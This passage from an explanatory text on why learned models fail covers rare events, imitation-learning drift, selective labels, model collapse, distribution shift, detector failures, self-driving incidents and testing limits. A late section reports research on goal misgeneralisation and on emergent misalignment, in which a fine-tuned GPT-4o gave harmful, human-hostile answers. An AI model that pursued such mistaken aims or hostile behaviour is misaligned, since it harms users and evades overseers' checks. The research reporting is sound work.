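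The estimate gives the total probability of the unseen kinds, but it does not identify them or predict whether the model will get them wrong. It also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the sample, and it depends on how the developer sorts cases into kinds. For example, the estimate is 100 percent if every photograph counts as its own kind and zero if the only kinds are "day" and "night".

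More data shrink the gap, but the kinds of event still missing tend to be the rarest. Suppose there are also 10,000 kinds that each occur in 1 in 10 million cases and together make up 0.1 percent of cases. Increasing the sample from 100,000 to a million cases nearly closes the gap left by the first 1,000 kinds, but the rarer kinds still unseen make up 0.090 percent of all cases, down only slightly from 0.099 percent.

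### The curse of rarity

This problem is severe for self-driving cars. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, write that dangerous situations are both rare and extremely varied, because weather, roads and other people's behaviour can combine in many ways. In driving data, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one. The usual methods for unbalanced data, such as giving rare examples more weight, can typically handle ratios below a thousand to one. As cars become safer, they also meet fewer dangerous situations, so the data needed to improve them further becomes scarcer.

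Even when the data contain rare events, training may learn little from them. If one example in a million is critical and each training step uses a batch of 1,000 examples, about 999 batches in 1,000 will contain no critical example.

Liu and Feng prove a theorem about the noise this causes. They compare a training step calculated from all the data with one calculated from only the critical events. They assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the step on average, so its contributions only add noise, and they make a second assumption about the size of the contributions. The variance of the step from all the data is then at least 1/p times as large, where p is the share of critical events. If one event in a million is critical, that is a factor of at least a million. Liu and Feng say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity in powers of ten, so an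 event that is ten times rarer means ten times the variance.

The first assumption suits Liu and Feng's own application, in which simulated vehicles learn to provoke dangerous situations to test a self-driving car. It is less suitable for a car learning to steer, since ordinary driving contains plenty of information about steering. Liu and Feng consider the assumptions a convenience for the analysis and do not think the problem depends on these being exactly true.

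One remedy is to collect or create more data on rare events. CCAT (2023), a transport research centre that Liu directs, says that test vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to encounter such events repeatedly. Simulation is much cheaper. University of Michigan Engineering reports that simulation data with a better mix of near misses and crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90 percent at the university's test facility. This is a large gain, but it comes from a test track and the university's own announcement. Simulators are also limited to the kinds of event that their designers or data include.

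### When one mistake leads to another

A system that acts can end up in situations its training data doesn't cover, because its actions affect what it encounters next. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy what a demonstrator does in each situation. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of her driving contain hardly any views from the edge of the road. If the program drifts towards the edge, it has few examples of how to steer back, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

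Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on the program's extra errors grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the demonstrator visited, and a run has T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar territory, where it gets every later step wrong. A mistake at step 1 then costs T mistakes, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. For small ε, the expected total is about

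ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ½εT²

The table shows the difference this makes when ε is 0.001.

| Steps in the run | Expected mistakes if the program always recovers | Expected mistakes if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

A held-out test on the demonstrator's recordings would show 99.9 percent accuracy in every row, because the recordings don't include situations caused by the program's own actions.

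*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011, first circulated in 2010) proposed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a way to collect the missing examples. The program first learns from the demonstrator's own runs. Then the program takes control, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken there. The program trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. If the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake within a few steps, the program's expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in a run.

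In a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers, training a program on more laps by a human expert did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the program almost never fell after 5 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, a program trained only on the expert's runs often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so its runs contained no examples of getting free. The program trained with DAgger learned to get free because it had gotten stuck during training.

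DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training and a learner that can safely make mistakes. Both are easy to arrange in a video game, but on a public road the program would have to drift towards the verge to learn how to return from it.

The growth with T² is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that ordinary imitation can match DAgger's proportional growth if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner can represent that behaviour and uses one rule for all steps, and training uses the logarithmic loss. This loss heavily penalises giving a low probability to an action the demonstrator took.

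The problem can be worse when a machine's actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that settle down by themselves after a disturbance. In the proof, as in the truth table, two different machines fit the demonstrations equally well, and any smooth, predictable rule that imitates the demonstrator closely makes at least one of them unstable. The problem disappears if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, and in the paper's simulations, committing to several actions at a time also reduced it. Foster and colleagues found no such growth for a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, once they had adjusted the reward for the length of the run, so the error does not always grow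 exponentially.

### Loans that nobody made

Training data can also be incomplete because earlier decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. A lender, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Records like these have selective labels.

Suppose 1,000 people without a credit history apply for a loan. Loan officers approve the 200 who make a good impression in an interview, and 10 of them default. A model trained on these loans, with data on credit history but not the interviews, will predict that 5 percent of such applicants default. The lender does not know whether the other 800 would have repaid, so the true default rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1 percent, if all 800 would have repaid, to 81 percent, if none would have.

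A held-out test has the same gap, because it can draw only on the 200 applicants who got a loan. It can't reveal any of the model's mistakes about the 800 whom the loan officers turned down.

The lender could estimate how many of the 800 applicants it rejected would have defaulted by granting loans to a random 100 of them. If 30 default, it can estimate that about 240 of the 800 would have defaulted, which puts the overall default rate at 25 percent instead of 5. At a loss of $5,000 per default, this costs $150,000. The lender can learn some of this more cheaply if it assigns applicants to loan officers at random and some officers are more lenient than others, because the lenient officers will have approved people whom the strict ones would have rejected. But even the most lenient officer rejects some applicants, and the lender still won't know whether they would have repaid.

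### Training on generated data

Rare cases can also vanish from data that once included them. Generative models have added large amounts of text and images to the web, and later models train on some of it. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the best-known result, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), as showing that indiscriminate training on generated data makes the tails of the original distribution (the rare cases) disappear. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) describes the remaining behaviour as drifting towards "degenerate approximations". Researchers call this decline model collapse.

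Rare events can disappear from the data when each model is trained on the output of the one before. Suppose 1,000 kinds of event each occur once in 100,000 cases on average. A real sample of 100,000 cases will miss about 37 percent of them. Each model then learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly, treats that data as complete, and generates 100,000 new cases to train the next model. Some kinds that appeared only once or twice in the real sample will be absent from the first generated one, and no later model can bring them back. The second dataset lacks about 53 percent of the kinds, the fifth 73 percent and the tenth 84 percent.

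Researchers disagree about how far real data can prevent collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls it inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but cites several studies in which keeping real data in every round reduced it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reported that collapse can be avoided if synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), however, describes one study that found collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and another that argued accumulation only delays it, so each round may need fresh real data.

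In the example, accumulation keeps the original 100,000 cases in every training set, so the 632 kinds they contain can never vanish from the data, although generated cases may come to outnumber them. Only fresh data can add the 368 kinds that were missing from the start. Another 100,000 real cases would supply about 233 of those.

Most of this research studies a closed loop, in which models train directly on each other's output. *Technohybridism* points out that outside the laboratory, people and institutions choose which machine-made text to keep. Their choices could preserve rare cases or remove them, depending on whether they keep unusual text or discard it as a mistake.

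### Does training on the web fill the gaps?

A network trained on much of the web probably still has many gaps in its training data, although defenders of large models argue that few remain. If a street scene varies in only 40 yes-or-no ways, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a billion photographs can show at most 0.1 percent of them. Size also doesn't guarantee variety. The National Academies committee notes that medical models trained on large, high-quality datasets still make errors when the equipment differs, and that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on other machines.

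A better version of the argument is that broad training gives a model general knowledge, which it can apply to combinations missing from its training data. People do something similar. Liu and Feng observe that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. They consider language models, and models that combine vision with language, a promising way to overcome the curse of rarity, but warn that these models still generate false information. General knowledge works well when the parts of a situation act independently, so a model that has learned about rain and about cyclists can probably handle a cyclist in the rain. General knowledge is less dependable when the parts interact, as the two switches of the staircase light do.

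The web also lacks some kinds of data. It cannot contain repayment records for people who never got a loan, and it contains few examples of how to recover from a particular model's mistakes. Language models that work as agents, taking many steps to complete a task, can be used to test how much such gaps matter.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, trained agents to fix software bugs. The student models, versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had already learned from a great deal of code and from thousands of successful runs by a stronger "expert" model. They still drifted away from the situations in the expert's runs, and drifted further the longer a run lasted. To fill this gap in the training data, the researchers let a student begin each task and had the expert take over at a random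 point, then trained the student on the expert's part of the successful runs. Compared with training on complete expert runs, this raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by a relative 14 percent for the smaller model and 13 percent for the larger.

The comparison with other systems is less clear. The larger model solved 40.0 percent of the problems. Lauffer and colleagues found that an earlier model of the same size solved 36.4 percent, but its developers reported 40.2 percent.

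A version of DAgger in which teacher and student take turns at random also works for such agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used it to train models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which solved 27.3 and 29.8 percent of the same benchmark, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best competing method. That method also trained the student on situations the student had got into by itself, so the margin does not measure how much those situations contribute. Lauffer and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this because it compares the new data with plain imitation.

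Both studies trained fairly small models, and larger ones may need less help. In one run that Lauffer and colleagues describe, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then took over, with no indication that another model had produced the earlier steps, and found and fixed it. A capable model can thus recover from a situation that a weaker one created. But the researchers trained only on successful runs, so this example does not show how often the expert fails to recover.

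## Unusual situations: failure outside the training data

Premise 3 of the argument against trust is that training does not determine how a model behaves in situations unlike its training data. Some differences from that data leave the model's predictions correct, while others make the data support the wrong answer.

### Four kinds of shift

Suppose the delivery firm's model predicts whether a parcel will be late (y) from facts about its trip (x). Let P be probabilities in the training data and Q be probabilities in later use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, sorts distribution shifts by which probabilities change and which stay the same.

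| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(x) ≠ Q(x) | P(y given x) = Q(y given x) | The firm makes more country trips, which are late as often as before |
| Label | P(y) ≠ Q(y) | P(x given y) = Q(x given y) | Flu becomes more common but has the same symptoms |
| Concept | P(y given x) ≠ Q(y given x) | Nothing in particular | A new bypass makes slow trips fast |
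| Subpopulation | The share πₖ of each group k in P = Σ πₖPₖ | Each group's own distribution Pₖ | A clinic for adults starts to treat more children |

Under covariate shift, a model can stay right about every trip. If 10 percent of town parcels and 40 percent of country parcels are late, the overall share of late parcels rises from 25 to 37 percent when country trips go from half of all trips to nine in ten, but the two rates the model learned still hold. The danger comes from trips that the data hardly cover, such as the firm's motorway run.

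Label shift changes the right answer for the same input. Suppose 90 percent of people with flu have a fever, and so do 10 percent of people without flu. When 1 percent of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has an 8 percent chance of having flu. When 30 percent have flu, the chance is 79 percent. A clinic that knows the new rate can recalculate the probability without retraining the model.

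Concept shift is harder to repair because the old records now support a false conclusion. For example, once a bypass opens, reweighting the records of earlier trips will not produce the new travel times.

Under subpopulation shift, a model's average error can rise even though its error rate for each group stays the same. A model that is wrong about 2 percent of adults and 20 percent of children has an overall error rate of 3.8 percent when nine in ten patients are adults, and 11 percent when half are.

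Zhao warns that the names for types of distribution shift are diagnoses and guarantee nothing. A hospital that calls its problem covariate shift is assuming that the same X-ray still indicates the same disease, and that assumption has to be checked.

### Natural, crafted and merely unfamiliar inputs

All four shifts can happen without anyone intending harm, but an attacker can also craft an input to make a model fail, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier misreads it. A low failure rate in ordinary use does not protect against such attacks. Even if a model misreads only one in a billion of the images a car's camera might take, an attacker can search for such an image and show it to every passing car.

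Protection against attackers does not extend to natural shifts either. A proof that a classifier withstands small changes to pixels relies on a threat model, a list of what the attacker may change. Zhao points out that natural shifts need not stay within that list; snow, for example, changes far more than a few pixels.

Models and people can also differ in which inputs are unusual for them. An input is out of distribution if the training distribution rarely or never produces it, however ordinary it looks. Two X-rays that look alike to a radiologist may come from different scanners, only one of which supplied training images. Conversely, a disease that a young doctor has never seen may appear thousands of times in the training data. So people can't reliably tell by looking at an input whether it is out of distribution. For most commercial models, they can't check the training data either,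 because most developers don't publish it.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known guarantee for a model that moves from one setting to another. It applies to yes-or-no predictions:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + distance + λ

A held-out test estimates the error in the old setting. The distance compares the inputs in the two settings and ignores the right answers. Two rules that the model could have learned may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and the distance is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any one of these rules can achieve, adding its errors in the two settings.

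The proof compares the model with the best single rule, h*. In the new setting, the model can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. The model's rate of disagreement with h* in the new setting exceeds the rate in the old one by at most the distance between the settings. In the old setting, the model and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

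For example, suppose the firm's old trips are spread evenly between 0 and 10 km, its new ones are spread evenly between 5 and 15 km, and its model can learn only rules of the form "late if longer than t". The rules t = 0 and t = 5 disagree on half of the old trips and none of the new ones. No other pair has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.5. If parcels are actually late on trips over 12 km, λ is 0, because the rule t = 12 makes no errors on old or new trips. But no old trip was longer than 10 km, so every t from 10 upwards fits the old data perfectly. If training returns t = 15, the model will be wrong on 30 percent of the new trips. The bound on its error is 50 percent, the same as for t = 12, which makes no errors.

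Now suppose that trips over 5 km used to be late, but because of roadworks the shorter ones are late instead. The new trips have the same lengths as the old ones, so the distance is 0. Every rule is wrong about each trip length in exactly one of the two settings, so λ is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100 percent. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes more generally that when λ is large, a developer cannot expect to find a good rule for the new setting by training only on the old one. Measuring λ usually takes some labelled examples from the new setting, which the developer lacks.

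The distance is also a problem for large networks. A network that can learn to tell old inputs from new ones can also represent two rules that agree on nearly all the old inputs and disagree on nearly all the new ones, which pushes the distance close to 1. Zech and colleagues' classifier identified an X-ray's hospital more than 99.9 percent of the time. For a network of that kind, the bound gives almost no information about how well a pneumonia model will work when it is moved between those hospitals.

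One response is to train the network so that its internal description of an image doesn't reveal where the image came from. This reduces the distance between the two hospitals' data, but it can increase λ. If patients at one hospital are sicker, or the two hospitals need different rules, the description loses information needed for the diagnosis.

When a bound is uninformative, good performance in the new setting needs some other justification. Performance can still be perfect, as it was for t = 12 in the example. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) also starts from the premise that success depends on similarities between the two distributions, and examines which similarities a learner has to assume.

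### Preparing for a shift

Developers who know what kind of shift to expect can train for it. Suppose one medical model is wrong about 2 percent of adults and 20 percent of children, while a second is wrong about 5 percent of adults and 8 percent of children. If the training data has nine adults for every child, ordinary training selects the first model, because its average error is 3.8 percent and the second's is 5.3 percent. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the error of the group with the highest error, so it selects the second. If children later make up half the patients, the second model's average error is 6.5 percent, compared with 11 percent for the first.

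This method only works if the data includes enough children and identifies them as children. Zhao notes that it cannot protect a group that is missing from the training data, and that the average for a broad group can hide failures within it. For example, the error rate might be 8 percent for children overall but 40 percent for newborns.

Invariant risk minimisation uses data from several training environments to look for features whose best prediction rule is the same in all of them. If one of the delivery firm's depots packs glass in red boxes and another packs it in brown ones, colour fails this test and contents pass. If both depots use red, colour passes too. So whether the method removes a shortcut depends on how the environments differ.

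### What the benchmarks found, 2019 to 2022

Even an unintended shift in the data can greatly reduce accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The models' ranking barely changed, and each one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, which is evidence against the suspicion that developers had merely tuned their models to the old test. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and it disappeared when they kept only the photographs whose labels annotators agreed on most readily.

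*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) gathered ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. In one of them, a model looks for tumours in images of tissue. With standard training, the model was 93.2 percent accurate on new images from the hospitals in the training data and 70.3 percent accurate on images from a different hospital.

These losses of accuracy often follow a pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy in a familiar setting against their accuracy in a shifted one. For several shifts, including new satellite images and new wildlife cameras, the points lay close to a straight line once the axes were suitably rescaled. In such cases, a developer can use earlier models' losses to estimate a new model's. But fitting the line requires labelled tests in the new setting,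 and some shifts, including the one in the tumour images, don't produce a line.

Broader training then moved some models well above the line. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model, CLIP, on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP and a standard classifier both scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60.2 percent and the classifier 25.2 percent. The gap was smaller on ImageNetV2, where CLIP scored 70.1 percent and the classifier 64.3 percent. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) traced most of CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training images.

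Their finding affects how strongly premise 3 supports the argument. The web is full of sketches, so a sketch was probably much less unusual for CLIP than for a classifier that had seen only photographs. Broad training leaves fewer situations outside the data, but it gives no way to predict how the model will behave in those that remain.

### Common objects in uncommon views

Models that combine vision with language still do much worse on some everyday objects than on others. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on everyday photographs and street scenes, using about 40,000 yes-or-no questions in pairs such as "Does this image contain a car?" and "Does this image not contain a car?". Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each label fitted its picture. The researchers treated a label and its picture as out of distribution when the score was low or another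 label fitted better. Typical cases are objects at the edge of a scene or in an odd form. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | One model flagged the pair | Both models flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

Guessing would give 50 percent. GPT-4o's 65.1 percent is what a model would score if it always got 30 percent of the questions right and guessed the rest. On ordinary pairs, the share it always got right would be 84 percent.

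It is less clear that unfamiliarity caused the drop. Lin and colleagues used CLIP and BLIP-2 to select pairs that those two models handled poorly, and a small or half-hidden car is difficult for any model, however many such cars were in its training data. The photographs also come from public collections that developers often use for training. When Lin and colleagues selected pairs with two other models instead, the accuracy of the models they retested changed by no more than about two points. The difficulty therefore didn't depend on using CLIP and BLIP-2, but the check doesn't distinguish hard pictures from unfamiliar ones.

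Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest pairs from 63.5 to 73.5 percent, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs from 92.0 to 78.1 percent. These are older models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current ones fail. The pattern is still worth testing for, particularly in driving, where it is important to detect pedestrians who are partly hidden.

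### Detectors that accuse the wrong people

A detector of machine-written text gives a clearer example, because the researchers knew exactly what it had trained on. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a standard language model, to recognise machine-written peer reviews of scientific papers. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of human texts, the detector caught 99.9 percent of machine-written reviews, but only 3.4 percent of machine-written texts in MAGE, a benchmark with ten kinds of writing.

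A high AUC can hide such a failure. A detector trained on a different benchmark, MIRAGE, had an AUC of 0.92 on a collection of academic writing, so it usually ranked machine text above human text. But it caught only 4.2 percent of the machine text at the 1 percent setting, because some human texts got extremely high scores. When Shen and colleagues left one kind of writing out of training at a time, the detector confidently labelled most human texts of that kind as machine-written. A school that kept the old threshold would falsely accuse students of submitting machine-written work.

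Detection also transferred better in one direction than the other. The detector trained on peer reviews caught 34 percent of machine text in the academic collection, while the one trained on the academic collection caught 83 percent of machine-written peer reviews. Both detectors were nearly perfect on text from their own collections. The distance and λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound are the same in both directions, so the bound cannot explain the difference.

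Training on several benchmarks together helped, but accuracy on a new one remained far below its usual level. Training on a few examples from the new setting helped much more. In the academic collection, it raised accuracy on an unfamiliar subject from 72.7 to 91.5 percent. This is an easy fix when the change of setting is known and stable, but it comes too late for people the detector wrongly accuses before the extra training.

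### When the users change

A language model's users and their requests also change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models. They trained small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on requests from one period, user group or region and tested them on requests from another. They compared each model's answers with those of the same base model trained on requests like those in the test, using GPT-4o to judge which answer was better.

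| New requests come from | Similarity to the training requests | Losses (%) | Wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 0.54 | 44 | 37 |
| Another user group | 0.61 | 87 | 2 |
| Another region | 0.05 | 88 | 1 |

The similarity score, called MAUVE, was 0.96 for random samples of the same requests. On average across the three loss rates, the model lost 73 percent of comparisons. The study describes this as a large performance drop, but a model could lose nearly every comparison by a small margin and still be useful.

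The size of the shift does not explain the differences between the rows. Requests from another user group resembled the training requests more than later requests did, yet the model lost twice as often on them. The design of the comparisons may be part of the reason. In the comparison over time, the opponent's training data also covered the earlier months, so the two models had learned from much the same material, unlike in the other comparisons. Frequent users also reuse templates, as Seegmiller and Preum observed, so an opponent trained on the same group may have already seen nearly identical requests.

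The modest loss over time is therefore the more useful figure for a developer who keeps retraining on all past requests. The study gives good reason to collect some requests from new users before moving a specialised model to them. It doesn't show how much worse the model's answers to those users would be, and its models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Changes that leave no trace in the data

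A developer can compare old and new inputs and correct for the differences, as the delivery firm did when it reweighted its country trips. That correction failed when drivers left out late trips for a reason missing from the records. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) shows that language models have the same problem, because some of what changes is outside the text, such as who wrote it, and some is in the text but gets lost when a model turns the words into numbers.

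They put a limit on the damage:

true loss ≤ corrected estimate + s × σ × ν

Here σ measures how badly the visible facts predict the model's loss from case to case, and ν measures the size of the correction's weights, which grow as the new setting departs from the old. Both can be calculated from the data. The remaining factor, s, is the strength of the missing facts, and it is large if they would both explain the model's mistakes and distinguish the new cases from the old. Suppose the corrected estimate of the loss is 0.20, σ is 0.4 and ν is 1.5. The true loss is at most 0.26 if s is 0.1, but could be as high as 0.50 if s is 0.5.

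One experiment tested GPT-4.1 with competition mathematics problems as the old setting and altered versions of them as the new one. The usual correction overestimated the model's performance on the altered problems, and the overestimate was larger when the alterations changed the logic than when they kept the method of solution the same.

The new limit can reach GPT-4.1's true performance if s is large enough, as any limit that keeps rising with s eventually will. The hard part is choosing s beforehand. The paper suggests estimating it by hiding some facts that the model has and measuring the effect. This is a sensible starting point, but the unknown facts may matter more than the known ones. When the researchers trained other models against this worst case, the best value of s was about 0.8 for judging the emotion in sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech. Larger values made the models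 worse, so no single safe setting suits every task.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The strongest evidence that models can handle unfamiliar situations comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like tasks from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was 0.50 percent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way.

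The March score did not prove that such models can't handle unfamiliar tasks. The September score alone doesn't show whether the model is better at learning new things or the games are less new to it. Each hidden game may be new to the model, but the foundation had released playable games of this type in a preview in July 2025, more than a year before the September score, and developers could have trained on similar ones. If they did, the games had become less unusual, as sketches had for CLIP.

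The harness, the software surrounding the model, also affects the score. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A user who relies on the model for an unfamiliar task is also relying on the harness.

In a game, a player can also press a button to see what happens, lose, and try again. Learning this way is valuable wherever failure does little harm, but on a road, a mistake on the first attempt can injure someone.

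### Unusual situations on the road

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but did not brake for another second because Uber had built in a delay to avoid false alarms.

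The NTSB found that Uber's system did not consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, though they are a common sight for human drivers. More training images of pedestrians might therefore not have been enough. The engineers' rules for tracking and braking contributed at least as much as any gap in the training data. The NTSB said the probable cause of the crash was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's inadequate safety procedures.

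Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, have failed to stop for school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo recalled the software in December. School buses stop on the road every school day, so these cases are failures in ordinary traffic rather than edge cases.

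A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a different kind of failure. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a confirmation request to a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that responses were delayed, and some cars stood still and added to the congestion.

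A familiar situation may become unusual only because it happens everywhere at once. Suppose 1,000 self-driving cars each send one request for help a day, at random times, and the staff can answer 100 requests an hour. About 42 requests arrive in a typical hour, so the staff can keep up. If a power cut causes every car to send a request within the same hour, 900 go unanswered in that hour. A test of one car at one traffic light without power could easily miss this problem.

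### When the skill carries over but the aim does not

In most of the failures described so far, a system does its task badly in a new setting. A system can also remain skilled but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin.

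During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the program earned a reward for reaching it. The researchers then put the coin somewhere else. The program still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned identical rewards in training, so this is underspecification in a system that takes actions. Moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels made the failure much less common, but, as with the parcel firm's brown box, someone first had to realise that the two aims could differ.

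"Aim" here means a pattern of behaviour, whether or not the program wants anything. Losing competence and having the wrong aim look different and do different amounts of damage. A program that has lost its competence tends to fail early, and a supervisor will notice, while a program with the wrong aim keeps performing skilfully, so nothing looks wrong until someone checks what it is working towards.

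A mild version of this failure appears in language models. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) prompted the language model Gopher with examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When a new sum had no unknowns, the model often asked a needless question. It could do the arithmetic, but the examples were consistent both with always asking before answering and with asking only for missing values.

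In a more worrying case, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without telling them. They then asked the model a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same.

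Unlike in CoinRun, the training rewarded bad behaviour from the start, so the model had no good goal to learn. The bad behaviour it learned went beyond anything in the examples. These were consistent with both "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests", and further tests on code could not have shown how the model would answer questions about other subjects.

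## What testing can establish

According to premise 4, no available check closes the gaps left by the search and the data. Testing is the first check to consider, because it is how developers usually answer doubts about a learned model. Even a perfect test result leaves some failure rate that the test can't rule out, and a short calculation gives its size.

### The rule of three

Suppose the delivery firm has a model that reads address labels. It tries the model on n labels picked at random, and the model reads every one correctly. If the model misreads any given label with probability p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The firm can work out which p makes that chance exactly 5 percent:

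(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model reads n test labels without an error, the firm testing it can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model with a higher error rate would read all n labels correctly less than 5 percent of the time. The limit is 1 percent after 300 labels without an error, and 0.1 percent after 3,000. One misread label raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

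The 95 percent describes the method, which sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this model is good, because that probability also depends on what the firm knew about the model before the test.

### A billion hours

An error rate of one in a thousand may be good enough for a system that reads labels, and a firm can test for that in an afternoon. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes far longer. Under the rule of three, it requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines.

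Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so engineers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

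Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of its inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

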